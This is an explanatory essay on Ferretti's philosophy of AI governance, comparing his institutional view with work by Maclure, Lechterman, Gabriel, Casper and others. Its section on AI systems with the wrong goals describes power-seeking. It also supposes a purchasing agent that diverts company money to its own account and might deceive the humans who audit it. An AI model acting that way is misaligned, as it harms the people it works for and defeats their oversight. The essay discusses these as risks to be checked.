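Ferretti wants companies to help write the laws that will bind them. Their involvement is partly unavoidable because they know more about their systems than lawmakers do, but they also have a financial interest in weak rules. This could lead to regulatory capture, where an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve the industry instead of the public.

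It need not involve bribery or even bad faith. *Scoping AI Governance* describes an extreme form called "legal endogeneity", in which an institution decides what a law means and then applies it to itself. For example, a legislature might require companies to make their AI "explainable" but let them decide what counts as an explanation. The law would be binding, but the companies would be close to regulating themselves. *Scoping AI Governance* warns that careless cooperation between governments and companies can make the industry more powerful, though good co-regulation can reduce its power.

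Regulatory capture is a serious problem for Ferretti because it would undermine the legitimacy that is supposed to make governments better than companies. He does not discuss it in his blog post on the article, but his principles suggest a reply. If AI policy needs publicity and accountability, so does lobbying on it, and companies should publish what they tell lawmakers. Governments would also need enough experts of their own to check that information. His advice to help lawmakers is reasonable under those conditions, but otherwise it could give companies a respectable excuse for writing their own rules.

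### Reform inside firms, or a new division of labour

Jocelyn Maclure, who spoke on Ferretti's 2022 panel about democracy, has since defended a related view with Alexis Morin-Martel, a colleague at McGill University. In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn* (2025), they observe that public bodies, companies and charities have adopted a huge number of non-binding codes for AI, apparently without improving how AI organisations behave. They also call their approach institutionalist, but they count companies' own procedures among the institutions. They think designing good decision-making processes matters more than teaching good principles to individual engineers.

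They think such processes need binding law behind them because law gives companies a motive to change and helps settle what vague principles mean. "Fairness" in hiring software could mean that equal shares of men and women get interviews, or that equally qualified men and women have equal chances of getting one. When the two groups differ in qualifications, the software may be unable to satisfy both definitions. An engineer who believes in fairness still doesn't know which to choose, and a company free to choose may pick whichever is cheaper.

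Maclure and Morin-Martel agree with Ferretti that voluntary codes are not enough, but they give managers more practical guidance than he does. A company might, for instance, let a review team stop a product launch and protect that team from pressure by the sales department. Ferretti could accept all of this as a way of complying with the law. He would probably object only if companies treated their internal reforms as an alternative to legislation, which Maclure and Morin-Martel do not want either.

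Ted Lechterman, a political theorist at IE University in Spain, says in *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor* that the division of moral labour needs "at best, a major upgrade, and at worst, a new operating system". Political philosophers who follow Rawls have traditionally applied principles of justice to society's basic structure, and only indirectly to a technology or a company. On that view, an AI developer has no duty to seek public input into how it trains a model, and seeking it might even amount to privatising a public responsibility.

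Some people now argue that AI models should themselves promote equality, or that developers should include the public in training them. Lechterman thinks this disagreement must be settled at the level of theory, because people who make rival proposals for AI governance often use the same words, such as fairness and accountability, but interpret and rank them differently. His worry is easy to understand if we imagine a country where most people use the same few models for news, schoolwork and job applications. The developers' decisions would then shape people's opportunities much as a school system does.

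Ferretti could reasonably reply that if AI is becoming part of the basic structure, the case for public control over it seems stronger. But he would then have to give up part of what makes the division of moral labour attractive, namely that it leaves companies free to pursue their own aims once they have followed the rules. A developer whose product works like a public institution could hardly claim the same freedom as a bakery, and the boundary between making the rules and following them would be much less clear.

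### Applying the rule to current AI laws

Companies now have some binding AI laws to follow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but according to AIhub, the Digital Omnibus proposal to amend it has pushed meaningful enforcement back to 2027–2028. Applying Ferretti's rule to these laws goes beyond what he wrote in 2021, but it seems clear that developers should comply in California and prepare to comply in New York. In Europe, they should help regulators make the rules workable instead of using the delay to weaken them, and voluntarily meet the postponed standards in the meantime. It is less clear whether the American laws are "adequate", since developers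 still write most of their safety frameworks themselves. If the laws are inadequate, then under Ferretti's rule companies would also have to support stricter ones.

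## What has he argued about value alignment and AI at work?

In *Value alignment without institutional change cannot prevent the societal risks* (2024), Ferretti argued that **value alignment** alone cannot prevent many of the harms AI may do to society. Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human or societal values. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to refuse to help with fraud, or test hiring software for racial bias. Ferretti presents institutional change as a complement to this work. He argued that a country may have to change even institutions that seem to have nothing to do with AI. Such changes would go beyond laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate AI developers directly.

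He presented an earlier version, titled "Just Background Institutions Must Tackle AI Risks, Value Alignment Is Not Enough", in June 2024 at the University of Bayreuth's *1st Bayreuth Workshop on AI Governance* (2024). The article came out that November in a special issue of LSE Public Policy Review. Kenneth Benoit (2024), in *AI and data science for public policy*, introduced the issue as a roadmap for governments that want to use AI responsibly in areas such as health care and justice.

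### Same system, different effects

Ferretti starts from what Rawls called the basic structure, meaning a society's major institutions. He says these institutions strongly influence how a new technology affects people, so the same technology will have different effects in societies with different institutions. He adds that in many cases AI reveals and amplifies a weakness that institutions already had, rather than creating a new problem. In those cases, making the AI system behave better would leave the weakness in place. He concludes that to benefit from AI while limiting its risks, societies need to change their institutions profoundly, sometimes including ones that seem unrelated to AI.

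In an invented example, companies in two countries install the same AI system to answer customers' calls. It is accurate and honest, treats callers equally and passes difficult cases to a person. In each country it replaces 1,000 workers. In one country people get health insurance through their employer, so the workers lose their insurance along with their pay. In the other, taxes pay for health care, so the workers keep theirs.

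The country with employer insurance had this weakness before AI. If 50 call-centre workers a year used to lose their jobs, they lost their insurance too, and few other people noticed. The new system makes the problem twenty times larger. Its developer could not fix this by changing how the system answers calls, because it already does that well. The country would have to change how it pays for health care, which few people would think of as AI policy.

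This goes beyond Ferretti's 2021 claim that the effects of knowledge depend on what people use it for. The companies in both countries use the system for the same purpose, but the results still differ.

A critic could reply that the developer might refuse to sell the system wherever workers depend on their employer for insurance. That would protect the workers, but customers would lose a cheaper and faster service. This reply does not refute Ferretti, because his conclusion is about getting the benefits of AI as well as limiting the risks. But his title does seem slightly too strong, since a society can sometimes avoid a risk by going without the technology.

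The claim that AI mostly exposes existing weaknesses is harder to assess, because in hindsight almost any harm looks like the fault of a weak institution. Suppose banks have identified customers by voice for decades without trouble, until AI can copy anyone's voice. We could say that the banks' procedure was always vulnerable, or that AI created the problem. Ferretti's word "reveal" suggests he would count hidden weaknesses like this one. But if every weakness that AI exposes counts as an old one, his claim is true almost by definition. The claim is more informative if we count only institutions that were already treating people badly, like the insurance system in the example. We would then need evidence to determine how many of AI's harms fit it.

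The change also probably doesn't always have to be profound. The country with employer insurance could pay for a year's cover for anyone who loses a job to automation, a modest reform that would prevent much of the harm. Ferretti could answer that such reforms leave people unprotected against the next technology, and he would often be right. But a government that cannot agree on a new health system should probably still help people in the meantime.

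Some researchers look for changes closer to the AI system itself. *Mapping AI value alignment practices*, a brief for Canada's social science research council (SSHRC), reviews ways to align AI with human, organisational and societal values. It also identifies the institutional changes needed to support those practices and prevent harm, especially in public services. An agency could manage this more easily than reforming the basic structure, though it would not help the call-centre workers.

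### What if the AI system has the wrong goals?

The call-centre system leaves people worse off even though it behaves as intended. Much alignment research is about a different danger, that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might try to gain money, computing power or influence because these are useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this power-seeking.

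Ferretti's conclusion does not fully apply to the danger of power-seeking AI, since better health insurance would not change such a system's goals. He limits the conclusion to cases where AI exposes and amplifies an existing institutional weakness, and he says that alignment is insufficient, not that it is unnecessary.

Institutions would still affect how much damage a misaligned AI system could do. Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's purchases begins sending money to an account it controls. If a person must approve every payment above £1,000 and an auditor checks the smaller ones, the agent may take only a few hundred pounds. Without those checks, it could empty the company's account. As Ferretti's argument would lead us to expect, the effects of the same faulty system depend on the institutions around it. But the checks don't correct the agent's goal, and a more capable agent might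 deceive the people who run them, so someone still has to solve the technical problem of giving it the right goal.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes power-seeking as an alignment problem that becomes a problem for society as AI systems gain influence. It also warns that even perfect alignment to a fixed target may leave severe risks, because competition, feedback loops and institutional responses can have effects that are hard to foresee. For instance, if many trading systems each followed their clients' instructions to sell when prices fall, every sale would lower the price further and set off more sales, which could cause a crash that no client wanted.

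Like Ferretti, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* recommends technical alignment as a complement to political and institutional measures. But it puts more weight on risks that emerge when humans and AI systems interact, whereas he emphasises pre-existing weaknesses. The crash could be an example of either, depending on whether we think the market's rules were already inadequate.

In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper makes a more political criticism. He thinks people often confuse alignment with safety, and that this benefits the leading AI companies. He says they acknowledge catastrophic risks but mostly describe them as technical problems, and the solutions they propose could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. This may well be true of some companies, but Ferretti's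 argument does not depend on it, because the call-centre workers would lose their insurance even if the developer had good motives.

### Gabriel on justice and AI

While Ferretti asks how the basic structure changes the effects of AI, Iason Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines how AI changes the basic structure. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, also works from Rawls, and thinks of major institutions as "sociotechnical systems" made up of people and technology. His examples include courts, welfare offices, and lenders that use algorithms to decide who gets a loan.

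In such places, Gabriel argues, AI changes the institution itself. In an example he takes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, a credit score can help cause the default it predicts. If a scoring system labels a borrower as risky, the lender charges more for the loan, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A one-year loan of £10,000 costs £500 at 5% interest and £2,000 at 20%, and some people who could have paid the £500 will fail to pay the £2,000.

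Gabriel concludes that Rawls's principles of justice apply to AI systems used in these institutions. Rawls applied the principles to practices that deeply affect people's life chances, and to practices needed to stop many separate transactions from adding up to unjust inequality. Gabriel thinks some AI systems now meet both conditions. The organisations that build and use these systems should therefore test them before use and explain in plain language how they perform. The systems also need a public justification, so a welfare office could not defend its software just by saying it serves the supplier's private goals. Finally, the systems should respect people's basic liberties and benefit the worst-off.

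Gabriel and Ferretti agree that we cannot judge an AI system in isolation, but they emphasise different things. Suppose a city uses AI to allocate 1,000 public homes among 5,000 eligible families. Gabriel's principles would require fair choices and reasons that the families could understand. But even a perfect system would leave 4,000 families without one, and Ferretti's approach directs attention to the housing policy that produced the shortage.

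The two views are compatible, and the city needs both. It has to build more houses because a fair algorithm doesn't increase the supply, but building the planned 4,000 will take ten years, and the city must decide fairly who gets a house in the meantime. Gabriel's view is more demanding for developers, however. Like Lechterman's worry, it challenges the division of moral labour, because a company would have to consider justice when it designs its software as well as follow the rules.

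### Aligning institutions as well

Gabriel also worked with Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and many others on *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which has a starting point closer to Ferretti's. The paper argues that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm if the operator's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. It proposes aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time with what people value.

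They think institutions often go wrong because information about people's values gets lost. A social media user may want meaningful connection with others. The recommendation system measures this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. By that stage, someone who scrolls compulsively for three hours looks like a better result than someone who arranges to meet a friend and logs off after ten minutes.

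To prevent this, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value". Most current methods represent what people want either as a ranking of preferences or as a written instruction. A ranking can record that someone chose to keep scrolling, but not whether the choice was considered or driven by addiction. A thick model would have more structure, including the reasons people have for their values and how those values support one another. An AI assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy more than the longest possible life.

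Ferretti's claim is stronger than theirs in one respect. They mainly criticise alignment with the intentions of a system's operators or users, which clearly falls short when an operator has bad aims. Ferretti thinks that even alignment with the values of society is not enough.

He would probably also doubt that better information can solve most of the problem. Even if a platform knew that its users wanted friendship, it would still lose advertising revenue if they scrolled less. Edelman and colleagues also want new economic mechanisms and regulatory institutions, but they acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. A liberal in Rawls's tradition would also ask who decides which desires count as real values. Edelman and colleagues say their approach leaves people free to choose their own values, but any model that separates values from fads and addictions needs a criterion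 for telling them apart.

They raise a fair difficulty for Ferretti in return. Technology changes quickly, while democratic regulation takes years or decades, and the profound reforms he wants are usually the slowest of all. His argument shows what alignment cannot do, but it does not solve this problem of speed.

### AI in the workplace

Ferretti's University of Greenwich profile lists no finished guidelines from his project on AI in workplaces and nothing from 2025 or 2026. But the profile is an unreliable record of his recent work, because its publication list omits the 2024 article and it still describes his chapter with Gosseries as forthcoming.

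He has also organised an event on the subject at Greenwich. The undated Luma registration page, *The Ethics of AI in Workplaces*, lists 29 people as attending and credits a BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant, a British Academy award. The grant and the event are good evidence that the research is under way, though we can learn little from them about his conclusions.

"Protecting employee privacy in the age of workplace analytics", which he took to Louvain, is the paper closest to the project. The profile lists it as work in progress. **Workplace analytics** is software that collects and analyses data about employees and their work. It might record how fast people type, whom they email or how long they are away from their desks. An employer can ask for consent, but an employee who fears losing the job is not very free to refuse.

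One way to protect employees would be to treat privacy as a basic liberty. Gabriel thinks privacy may now belong on Rawls's list of basic liberties, given how much AI systems can find out about people and influence their behaviour. Since basic liberties take priority for Rawls, a government could not then permit intrusive monitoring merely because it made firms more productive. Ferretti is also working on a paper called "Revising the priority of basic liberties", so he may want to change this part of Rawls's theory, but the profile does not connect the two papers.

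His 2024 argument suggests another approach, looking at the employment laws that apply where the software is used. Suppose a program wrongly marks a careful employee as lazy. The employee may be out of work within a week if employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, but has a chance to correct the mistake if employers must give a reason and hear a reply. A more accurate program would help in both cases, but stronger protection against dismissal would also help people the program still misjudges.

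In 2023 Ferretti gave a talk called "Ethical AI and bias mitigation in recruitment" at an industry conference on AI for recruiters. Hiring software can apply the same standard to everyone and still select more people from a richer area. Suppose 100 people from a rich district and 100 from a poor one apply for jobs. Because the rich district has better schools, 40 of its applicants have the required qualification, compared with 20 from the poor district. Software that invites every qualified applicant to an interview will invite twice as many people from the rich district.

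Gabriel would not be satisfied with this, because he thinks fair equality of opportunity may require AI tools to correct for social inequalities. An employer might, for example, use the software to find promising applicants without the qualification and then train them. Ferretti's 2024 argument implies that the schools need to change too. Training would help some of this year's applicants but not children still in the worse schools, and better schools would come too late for anyone applying now.
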